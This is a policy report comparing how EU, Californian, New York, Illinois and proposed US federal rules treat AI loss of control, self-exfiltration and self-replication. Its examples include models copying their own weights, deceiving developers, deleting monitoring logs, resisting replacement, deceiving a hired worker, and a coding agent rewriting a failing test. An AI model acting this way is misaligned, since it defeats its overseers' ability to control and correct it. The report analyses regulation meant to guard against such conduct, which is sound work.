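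The legal basis for the five-day rule is also open to dispute. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not mention stolen weights. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any others, so a developer whose model had exfiltrated its own weights without causing such harm could argue that no serious incident had occurred. The Office could reply that Measure 9.3 of the Code, which the developer signed, explicitly names self-exfiltration.

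A failed attempt could count as a near miss, the Code's term for a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. If a sandbox stops a model from uploading its weights, for example, the developer does not have to report the attempt within five days. But it must update its Model Report if the attempt materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable, and then give the Office the new version within five working days.

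### How the wording changed between drafts

The first draft of the EU's Code for general-purpose AI models, published on November 14, 2024, already ranked self-replication below loss of control. A summary by the law firm RPC, *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*, lists loss of control among the types of systemic risk and self-replication among the dangerous capabilities. Another law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *EU AI Act in Action*, describes the loss-of-control risk in the draft as the inability to control powerful autonomous models.

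The second draft followed on December 19 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). It differed from the final Code in several ways that affect replication.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the risk | Loss of human oversight | Loss of control |
| Place of self-replication | Listed as a capability only | Listed as a capability and as a possible cause of loss of control |
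| Place of evading oversight | Part of the description of the risk | Listed as a capability; the description of the risk mentions deception |
| When signatories consider the listed capabilities | When they analyse the risks they have identified | When they identify risks |

The description of the risk now mentions self-replication and no longer mentions evasion of oversight. But self-replication's inclusion in the list of capabilities matters less than it did. Under the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories would have committed to considering each listed capability when analysing the risks they had identified, so the scenario-writing company in the example above would have found it harder to ignore copying. The final text uses the list to identify risks, and loss of control is identified automatically.

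The drafters explained in the December text that capabilities "are not risks in themselves" and that many of those listed also have beneficial uses. They chose the main risks partly based on whether major international frameworks recognised them and whether developers could assess them. Self-replication arguably met both conditions, since recital 110 attributes the concern to international approaches and developers had already written tests for it. The drafters therefore seem to have left it off the main list because they considered it a capability rather than a risk.

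The third draft came out on March 11, 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* describes a simpler structure, with 16 commitments on safety and security. The preamble of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said that the absence of a specific commitment in the Code does not relieve providers of their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This statement would have been useful for a danger with no threshold of its own. The recitals of the final chapter do not repeat it, although the duty in Article 55 remains.

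The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* had promised the final text for May 2025, but the negotiations lasted until July. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether the Code should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to others, such as threats to fundamental rights. It calls the outcome a compromise, but notes that the four specified risks mostly reflect the traditional concerns of AI safety. Loss of control was among the five main risks in December and remains among the final four, while large-scale illegal discrimination was dropped.

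### Signatories and enforcement

The Commission's list of signatories, published at the start of August 2025, included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic. Meta had refused to sign. The three companies that had dropped replication as a trigger in their own policies thus agreed to a text that lists it as a possible cause of loss of control. They did not have to restore the old triggers, since they can choose other tiers under the Code.

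Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not exempt it from Article 55. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, the Code is voluntary and providers can comply in other ways. A company that has not signed still has to assess systemic risks and their sources, but it is not bound by the Code's list of four risks or by the promise to define measurable tiers for each of them.

Signing the Code offers less legal protection than some descriptions suggest. The Code's objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could accept that a signatory had followed every step and still conclude that its assessment of loss of control fell short of Article 55. *Regulating AI Agents* and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* both state instead that compliance with the Code creates a presumption of conformity with the Act.

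The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a provider, evaluate its model and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office carries out much of this work.

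The Office would find it difficult to win a case based only on a missing replication test, because it would have to show that the provider failed to assess or mitigate loss of control adequately. The provider could answer that it had covered the risk through other scenarios. The Office would have a stronger case if the provider's own tests showed that the model could obtain weights and computing power, and the provider did not address the result in its Model Report. A failure to report a self-exfiltration would be even easier to pursue, because the Code sets a deadline for reporting such incidents.

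The Office also needs people who can recognise what a Model Report leaves out. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had expected the systemic risk duties to cover only about 5 to 15 providers, but still wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also warned that nobody at the Office was responsible for tracking frontier AI developments and working out how they affected its work.

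## Evading the control of a developer or user in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models that evade control, but only if this could lead to deaths, serious injuries or property damage on a large scale. It does not mention self-replication, and a model need not copy itself to be covered. The act applies to frontier developers, which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

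Outsiders cannot always tell which companies qualify as large frontier developers. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted OpenAI as the only publicly known one, although Anthropic also publishes a compliance framework that addresses the act.

### The definition of catastrophic risk

Under the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

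1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
3. That activity will "materially contribute" to the harm.
4. The harm is on a large scale: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion.
5. The harm arises from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades "the control of its frontier developer or user" (the control clause).

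The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". A developer that had never tested for evasion might claim that it could not have foreseen the danger, but published research, such as the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests, makes that claim harder to defend. The definition covers storage and internal use as well as deployment, so it can apply to a model that never reaches customers, including one that takes its own weights from the developer's servers.

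The developer's activity does not have to be the only or main cause of the harm. The act excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's equity does not count. Replication would probably never reach the billion-dollar threshold if unpaid bills were the only harm. If each copy of a model needed 25 chips, which rent for $2 an hour each, a copy that never paid would cost its host $438,000 a year. About 2,300 such copies would have to run for a whole year to cause losses of $1 billion.

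The words "single incident" could exclude some cases of widespread harm. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a model might threaten hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times without any one incident being large enough to qualify. This matters for replication because copies can act separately. If 100 copies of an escaped model each did $11 million of damage to a different company, the damage would total $1.1 billion. California's Attorney General could argue that the escape was the single incident and that all the damage arose from it. The developer could reply that the July 2025 version of the bill also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", and that the legislature removed those words.

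### Evasion counts only with the harm

Under SB 53, evasion of control counts as a catastrophic risk only if the required deaths, injuries or damage are foreseeable. Summaries that list evasion as a catastrophic risk by itself omit this condition. If a model copied itself to a rented server, hid there for a month and did nothing else, it would have evaded control, but there would have been no catastrophic risk if nobody could have foreseen the required harm.

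The definition concerns a risk, so the harm need not have happened yet. The month on the server could count as evidence of a catastrophic risk if, for example, the model had also been probing the controls of a power grid.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, correctly ties evasion to the harm threshold. But it mentions only evasion of the developer's control, not the user's. Its phrase "scenarios such as" also implies that the three kinds of conduct are only examples, although the list is complete.

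Lawmakers' own documents sometimes make the misreading easy. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, lists evasion of control in its opening summary as a significant risk to society, alongside weapons and large-scale cyberattacks, but gives the harm threshold only later.

The control clause overlaps with the clause on cyberattacks and crimes, since an escaped model that killed 50 people would often do so through one or the other. It mainly adds coverage of accidents. For example, it would cover a leak that seriously injures 60 people, caused when an agent running a chemical plant overrides the operator's command to stop. The leak would not be a cyberattack in any ordinary sense, and a human who caused it by accident would probably not have committed murder or assault.

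The act may also cover some attacks that a person orders. The Institute for Law & AI writes that it does not cover a cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs a model to commit, however large the scale, but this seems too strong. The clause on crimes depends on whether anyone meaningfully oversees the conduct, and a person could order an attack and then leave the model to run it unsupervised. If the model also had to get around its developer's monitoring, it might be evading the developer's control even while obeying its user.

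### What "control" and "user" cover

The act defines neither word. "Control" does appear in its definition of an affiliate, but there it means one company controlling another.

"Evading control" could be read narrowly, to cover only a model that nobody can stop, or widely, to cover any model that disregards an instruction. The word "evading" favours something closer to the narrow reading, because a model that misunderstands an instruction is not evading anything. But the act calls for liberal construction to achieve its purposes, and its findings list loss of control among the dangers from "malicious uses and malfunctions". A court could therefore decide that a serious malfunction is enough.

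The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, proposed a more concrete measure of control, under which developers would disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The enacted text does not require this disclosure.

The act also does not settle whether "model" means the weights or each running copy. If one copy escapes while the developer still controls thousands of others, it is unclear whether the model has evaded control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has little control over the downloaded copies, so in practice only the user's control would matter for them.

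A "user" could be the person who types a request or the business that builds a product on the model. In its April summary, the Senate committee used the phrase "developers or deployers", even though the bill before it already used "developer or user". This suggests that the committee was thinking at least partly of businesses, but it is weak evidence of what the legislature meant.

Because the clause says "developer or user", evading either one is enough. Read literally, it would even apply to a model that refused orders from a criminal who had stolen it, since the criminal would be its user. The harm threshold excludes most such cases, because a refusal will rarely kill or injure more than 50 people.

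No agency has the job of clarifying these terms. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act every year, starting by January 2027, but only to its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". A court may therefore be the first to give an authoritative reading of "control".

### Critical safety incidents

The act separately defines the events that developers must report. This definition is narrower than the one in the bill before the Assembly in July 2025.

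| Event | Harm needed in July 2025 | Harm needed in the enacted act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a model's weights | None | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
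| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None | None, but the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The act does not define "loss of control" either, but the term seems wider than evasion because people can lose control through their own neglect, without the model doing anything. For instance, they might lose the only password to the account an agent runs on. The harm threshold is also far lower, since one injured person is enough, but property damage does not count. If an escaped model did $900 million of damage and injured nobody, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control or as a catastrophic risk that had materialised.

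A press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, gives "loss of model control" as an example of an incident that developers must report. It does not mention the requirement that someone must have died or been hurt.

The injury requirement also limits what developers must report about self-exfiltration. The act does not specify who must exfiltrate the weights, so a model uploading its own weights could qualify, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have to report the same event within five days even if nobody was hurt.

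Deception is the only event that must be reported even if it causes no harm. For example, if an agent doing ordinary coding work deleted the logs that its developer uses to monitor it, the developer would have to report this if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first. Deceiving a user is not enough, because the clause protects only the developer's controls. The exception for tests covers those designed to elicit deception, but apparently not deception that appears unexpectedly in a test of something else, such as programming skill.

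### Reports, internal use and penalties

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also submit reports, but cannot obtain developers' reports under California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office must produce an anonymised summary of the reports every year.

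The act addresses evasion most directly in its rules on internal use. Each large frontier developer must explain in a published framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including risk from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must also send the Office a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The July version would have made developers publish these assessments, but under the final act the summaries are confidential.

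SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety incidents from retaliation for reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* overstates the difficulty when it argues that this protection applies only after someone has been hurt, unless the employee accurately predicts a catastrophe. Still, an employee who discovered that a model could evade its developer's control would also need reason to think that casualties or damage on the required scale might follow. All employees are protected if they report a violation of the act itself.

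A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, while the maximum under the EU's AI Act is at least 3%. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

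Letting a model evade control is not itself a violation of SB 53. If a model escaped and killed 60 people, its developer would owe no penalty under the act as long as it had followed its framework, made no misleading statements and reported the incident in time. The developer might still be liable under other laws, which the act leaves in place.

### How the control clause entered the law

SB 53 replaced Senate Bill 1047, an earlier bill by Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against "critical harm", but its definition of that term did not mention control.

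| Text | Treatment of control | Main harm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Absent from the definition of critical harm; "escape of the model weights" can be a safety incident | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage |
| SB 53, March 2025 | Evading the control of a developer or user is one way to cause a "critical risk" | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
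| SB 53, July 2025 | Evading control is a "dangerous capability" | The same |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Evading control is one of three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

SB 1047 came closer to addressing copying than SB 53 does. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and any copies they controlled, but not escaped copies, which are the hardest to stop. The bill also counted a model's autonomous behaviour "other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes an earlier version whose list of hazardous capabilities did not include evading control.

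The control clause was in SB 53 by March 5, 2025, when AGORA collected the text in *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025). The bill then dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, so the clause helped determine which warnings the law would protect. The duties to publish frameworks and report incidents came later.

None of the legislative analyses explains why the drafters added the clause. SB 1047 listed weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, followed by a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. The March version of SB 53 has much the same list, but with evasion of control in place of the catch-all. The drafters may have wanted to replace a vague category with a specific one, though this is only an inference from the bills' wording.

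Supporters later justified the bill as a whole by citing a report on regulating frontier AI, which Newsom had requested from a group of experts after the veto. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes a letter in which the bill's sponsors noted that the report found "growing evidence" of risks including loss of control, and wrote that SB 53 aimed to address them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the report's statement that the evidence had grown even since its March draft. But the final report came out in June, when the clause had been in the bill for at least three months, so it is better evidence of why the clause survived than of why the drafters wrote it.

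*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 11 hearing, comes closest to a justification. The expert group had advised lawmakers to focus on dangers earlier technologies did not pose. The committee reasoned that models can act with little or no human prompting and so can evade control in ways earlier technologies could not.

The committee's examples vary in relevance. In one experiment, a model facing replacement inserted its code into the computer meant for its successor. This is the closest the committee comes to discussing self-replication. In another, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and told the worker that it was a person with impaired vision. The worker was neither the model's developer nor its user, so this example shows deception more than evasion of control as the act describes it.

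Wiener changed the bill heavily in early September. The amendments lowered the casualty threshold to 50, merged the list of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk, limited several reportable incidents to those that cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener why he made these late changes, he said he could not recall the details. The legislature disclosed no records of direct communication with him or his staff.

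### What developers decide for themselves

The act prescribes no test for evasion and leaves large developers to set their own thresholds. Evading control is part of the act's definition of catastrophic risk, so a framework that omitted it would be hard to defend. But a developer could base its threshold on something other than replication, as it could under the EU's Code. It might even explain that it has set no threshold because it believes current models cannot evade control well enough to cause a catastrophe.

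The July version of the bill would have required developers to describe how they test for catastrophic risks, including the risk of models evading control. The enacted text omits that requirement, although the Assembly committee's September analysis still described the frameworks as covering whether risks arise from misuse or "model evasion".

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to promise little. A company that promises a replication test before every release breaks the law if it skips one, but a promise only to "consider" evasion is hard to break.

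The act also makes it harder to drop a commitment quietly. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If this rule had applied in 2024 and early 2025, it could have covered the removal of a replication threshold. But the act sets no standard for the justification, so the brief explanations that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave at the time might have satisfied it.

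## How other laws and bills word the same danger

New York and Illinois copied California's clause on evading control almost word for word, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, repeats it with small changes. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, relies more on a list of events, such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would require developers to test for loss of control. None of these texts treats self-replication as a separate danger.

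### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53. The RAISE Act became law on December 19, 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. Amendments then replaced the whole text. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

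The original bill covered evasion of control in its testing requirements but not in its definition of "critical harm". Print 6953-A, which the New York State Senate published before the version that passed, defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model that, with limited human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a human did it. Developers also had to describe how their tests assessed whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that made critical harm more likely.

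The bill also listed reportable incidents, and Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* confirms that the list was in the version that passed. It included a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", the escape of a model's weights, and the critical failure of technical controls. California's vetoed SB 1047 used much the same language. An incident didn't have to hurt anyone, but it had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A model that uploaded its own weights to an outside server could easily have met that test.

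The amended text in the New York State Senate's bill S8828 (2026) replaces critical harm with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes evading the control of a "frontier developer or user". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the two definitions identical. New York thus moved evasion from the testing rules into the definition of the danger and dropped the requirement to describe a test for it, as California had done in September 2025.

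New York also adopted California's narrower list of incidents. Exfiltration of weights and loss of control now count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Developers therefore no longer have to report a model that uploads its weights and harms nobody, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The remaining differences from California are mostly procedural. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has good reason to believe one has. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. From 2028, that office must publish an annual report with any updates it recommends to the act. It could therefore propose a definition of "control" if the word caused problems, but California's Department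 of Technology has no remit to do so.

### Illinois's SB 315

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the third state with a law of this kind (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The law takes effect on the same day as New York's act.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to those of California and New York, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* agrees. The definition has the same harm threshold, single-incident requirement and clause on evading control. The questions California left open, such as whether one escaped copy means "the model" has evaded control, therefore arise in Illinois too.

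Illinois's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires. An audit could reveal that a developer skipped a test it had promised. But if the auditor checks the developer against the developer's own framework, the audit will not add a replication test that the framework lacks. Illinois also directs its emergency management agency to issue guidance, which could eventually explain what evading control means.

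Illinois, like New York, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists loss of control among the reportable events without mentioning an injury requirement. This is weak evidence that Illinois dropped the requirement found in California's SB 53, because Senator Wiener's press release on SB 53 also left it out.

### The FRONTIER Act

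Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it still before House committees in early September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's harm threshold and its three kinds of conduct. Its control clause covers a model "evading control of such developer or a user", which makes it a little clearer than California's wording does that evading any single user is enough.

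The incident list in the FRONTIER Act has changed more. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, their exfiltration and loss of control are all reportable, and the bill drops the condition that somebody must have died or been injured. It defines 22 terms, but not "control" or "loss of control". This gap matters less for incident reports in California and New York, because a developer usually knows whether its model has injured someone, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the duty to report would depend on what "loss of control" means.

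The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, whose author is not a lawyer, reads the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. This reading has some support because the bill exempts tests designed to elicit deception but has no similar exemption for loss of control. But if an agent reaches a website its sandbox should have blocked and an engineer ends the process a minute later, it is debatable whether anyone lost control of it. A company might report hundreds of such events or none, depending on how cautious it is.

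The bill leaves the details to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and to independent verification organisations. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and license the verifiers, which would have to submit their proposed benchmarks and methods. Each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier. Whether those developers had to undergo a replication test could therefore depend on the verifier's plan and on what the Under Secretary accepted.

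The government's power to intervene is narrower than its right to information. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", and for a renewable 90 days on a final one. This brings back California's harm threshold. If a model copied itself to a rented server and stayed idle, its developer would probably have to report this, but the Secretary could act only if there were a present or impending risk of mass harm.

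The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of such laws. If federal rules displaced those laws, the definition of the danger would change little, but in California and New York developers would have to report more escapes.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic dropped its own replication threshold in 2024 and now wants Congress to make loss of control a legal category. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test their most capable models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research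 that could make the other three worse.

Anthropic's proposal covers loss of control more firmly than California's SB 53, which makes evasion one part of a definition and lets the developer decide what to measure. Each covered developer would have to run evaluations for loss of control, publish a summary of the results, assess the remaining risk at least every six months, and let an independent evaluator criticise the assessment in public. But the proposed duties don't define loss of control or mention self-replication. The developer would still choose the evaluations, so it could comply by testing only for sabotage and concealment.

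Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, but would require developers to report exfiltration of weights within 15 days even if nobody was hurt. They would still have to report loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury. If a model exfiltrated its own weights, the wider reporting duty could alert the government before the copy did any damage.

*Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) summarizes a Politico report on a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Washington. The company told Politico that the draft represents its June proposals. Under the draft, an evaluator who saw a danger of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the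 model's release.

The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, an AI-enabled cyberattack, or an AI company losing control of a model or agents. If the article's description reflects the draft's wording, that wording is narrower than California's in one respect, since it covers the developer's control but not the user's. It may be broader in another, because "agents" could include running copies of a model, which would help answer whether one escaped copy counts. The same article mentions Anthropic's recent warning that a self-replicating AI worm could spread without data centres. The draft's language on loss of control or cyberattacks could cover such a worm, but the article does not list replication as a separate trigger.

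### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. In *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, a press release from Lieu's office, one supporter says that no law yet guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems, which is true of SB 53.

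News reports gave sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, and unauthorised access to the model's own weights as triggers for such an order. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the draft of July 13 that Lieu posted, contains all three. Its term for a trigger is a "covered incident", and it lists four:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
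2. The system does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires any harm, and its threshold is far below California's. The fourth includes four examples of a loss-of-control scenario: unauthorised access to the weights, disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, and subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

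The list does not include copying. The item on weights covers one step towards it, unauthorised access, and applies even if the model only opens the files. But an agent that starts a copy from published weights has probably not gained unauthorised access. An agent could also persuade an engineer who has permission to open the files to move the weights, without ever touching them itself.

The item on weights may be narrower than news summaries suggest. Anadolu Agency presents unauthorised access as a loss-of-control scenario in itself, but the bill defines the scenario as a system pursuing an unintended goal, "including with respect to" the four examples. If an operator tells an agent to keep a website online no matter what, and the agent breaks into the weight storage to back itself up, it is still pursuing the operator's goal, so the definition may not cover it. The government could reply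 that obtaining the weights had become a separate, unintended goal, but the bill does not define "goal". Nobody can observe a language model's goals directly, so this part of the list is no easier to apply than "evading control".

The incidents count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exemption makes sense for a test in which researchers invite a model to resist shutdown, but it is unclear whether it still applies when a model leaves the test environment and acts on real systems. Anadolu Agency suggests that the July incident involving OpenAI's models, which prompted the bill, might not have triggered it.

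A company that becomes aware of an incident would have 15 days to report it. The Secretary could then order a response proportionate to the danger, from slowing the model down to shutting it down completely. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but only while complying with the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

These powers are weakest against a copy that has already escaped. The Secretary can give orders only to companies that offer the model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, which will usually mean the developer, not the cloud company whose hardware the copy is renting. The bill does not make clear whether a developer must be able to shut down copies outside its own systems. No developer could honestly promise to do that, but without that requirement the kill switch would work only on the copies that are easiest to stop.

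The bill had not become law by mid-September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* listed it with the FRONTIER Act among bills under consideration and reported that the House had one more week to act before breaking until after the midterm elections.

### Applying a list and applying a phrase

The wording affects what a developer must tell the government when a model escapes. If nobody is hurt and the model has not deceived its developer, what must be reported depends on whether the model took its own weights or escaped control in some other way.

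| Text | Must the developer report that a model took its own weights? | Must it report another escape from control? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | No | No |
| RAISE Act as first passed | If this shows an increased risk of critical harm | If this shows an increased risk of critical harm |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes, if it counts as loss of control |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Yes | No |
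| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably, outside structured testing | If it matches an item on the list, outside structured testing |

A list is easier to apply. An engineer can check the logs to see whether a model edited the script that should have stopped it, without having to define control. If the engineer stops the model by another method a minute later, the Kill Switch Act still applies because the interference has already happened. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company's lawyers could argue that control was never lost.

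Experience with other laws suggests that general terms can stay unsettled for years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another proposed federal framework, notes that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks passed, the "critical" incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition. The institute adds that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, and criticises a plan for a government centre to develop them later with the companies being measured. The same objection applies in part to the FRONTIER Act, under which a developer hires its own verifier, although the bill requires the verifier to be independent of the AI industry.

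A general phrase can cover methods nobody has thought of. "Evading control" could apply to an agent that gets an engineer to move its weights, one that starts copies from public files, or one that pays for its own server with money it has earned. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for this kind of flexibility. Instead of fixing technical standards in the statute, the Act leaves them to verifiers, who can change their tests as models improve.

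The Kill Switch Act begins its examples with a general phrase about unintended goals, which suggests that its drafters saw the problem. A 2025 bill that would have given the Secretary of Energy a role in overseeing advanced AI had already used general phrases, including "loss-of-control scenarios" and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But a phrase broad enough to cover every new kind of escape may also cover a coding agent that rewrites a failing test to make it pass. That agent is pursuing an unintended goal in a sense, but its behavior hardly warrants Homeland Security's involvement.

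A general phrase works well in rules on what developers must assess in advance, because developers have months to think about unusual routes to a loss of control and an agency can object if they miss one. Incident reports are due within days, so a list suits them better. The list would need to include a model starting an unauthorised copy of itself, and there would need to be a way to add other items. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, but it doesn't let the Secretary update the list of incidents, so only Congress could add copying to that list.

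## How developers' current documents treat loss of control and self-replication

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document to meet their duties under SB 53 and similar laws. OpenAI's document combines the Code of Practice's definition of loss of control with SB 53's wording on evasion, but does not list self-replication as a cause. In their voluntary frameworks, Anthropic now focuses on sabotage by models that companies already trust, and Google DeepMind now focuses on models that can hide what they are doing.

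### Why some developers keep two documents

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish and follow. It is also the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU's Code. OpenAI still uses its voluntary Preparedness Framework to set out its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

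Anthropic made a similar division when it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy still describes what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from legal requirements.

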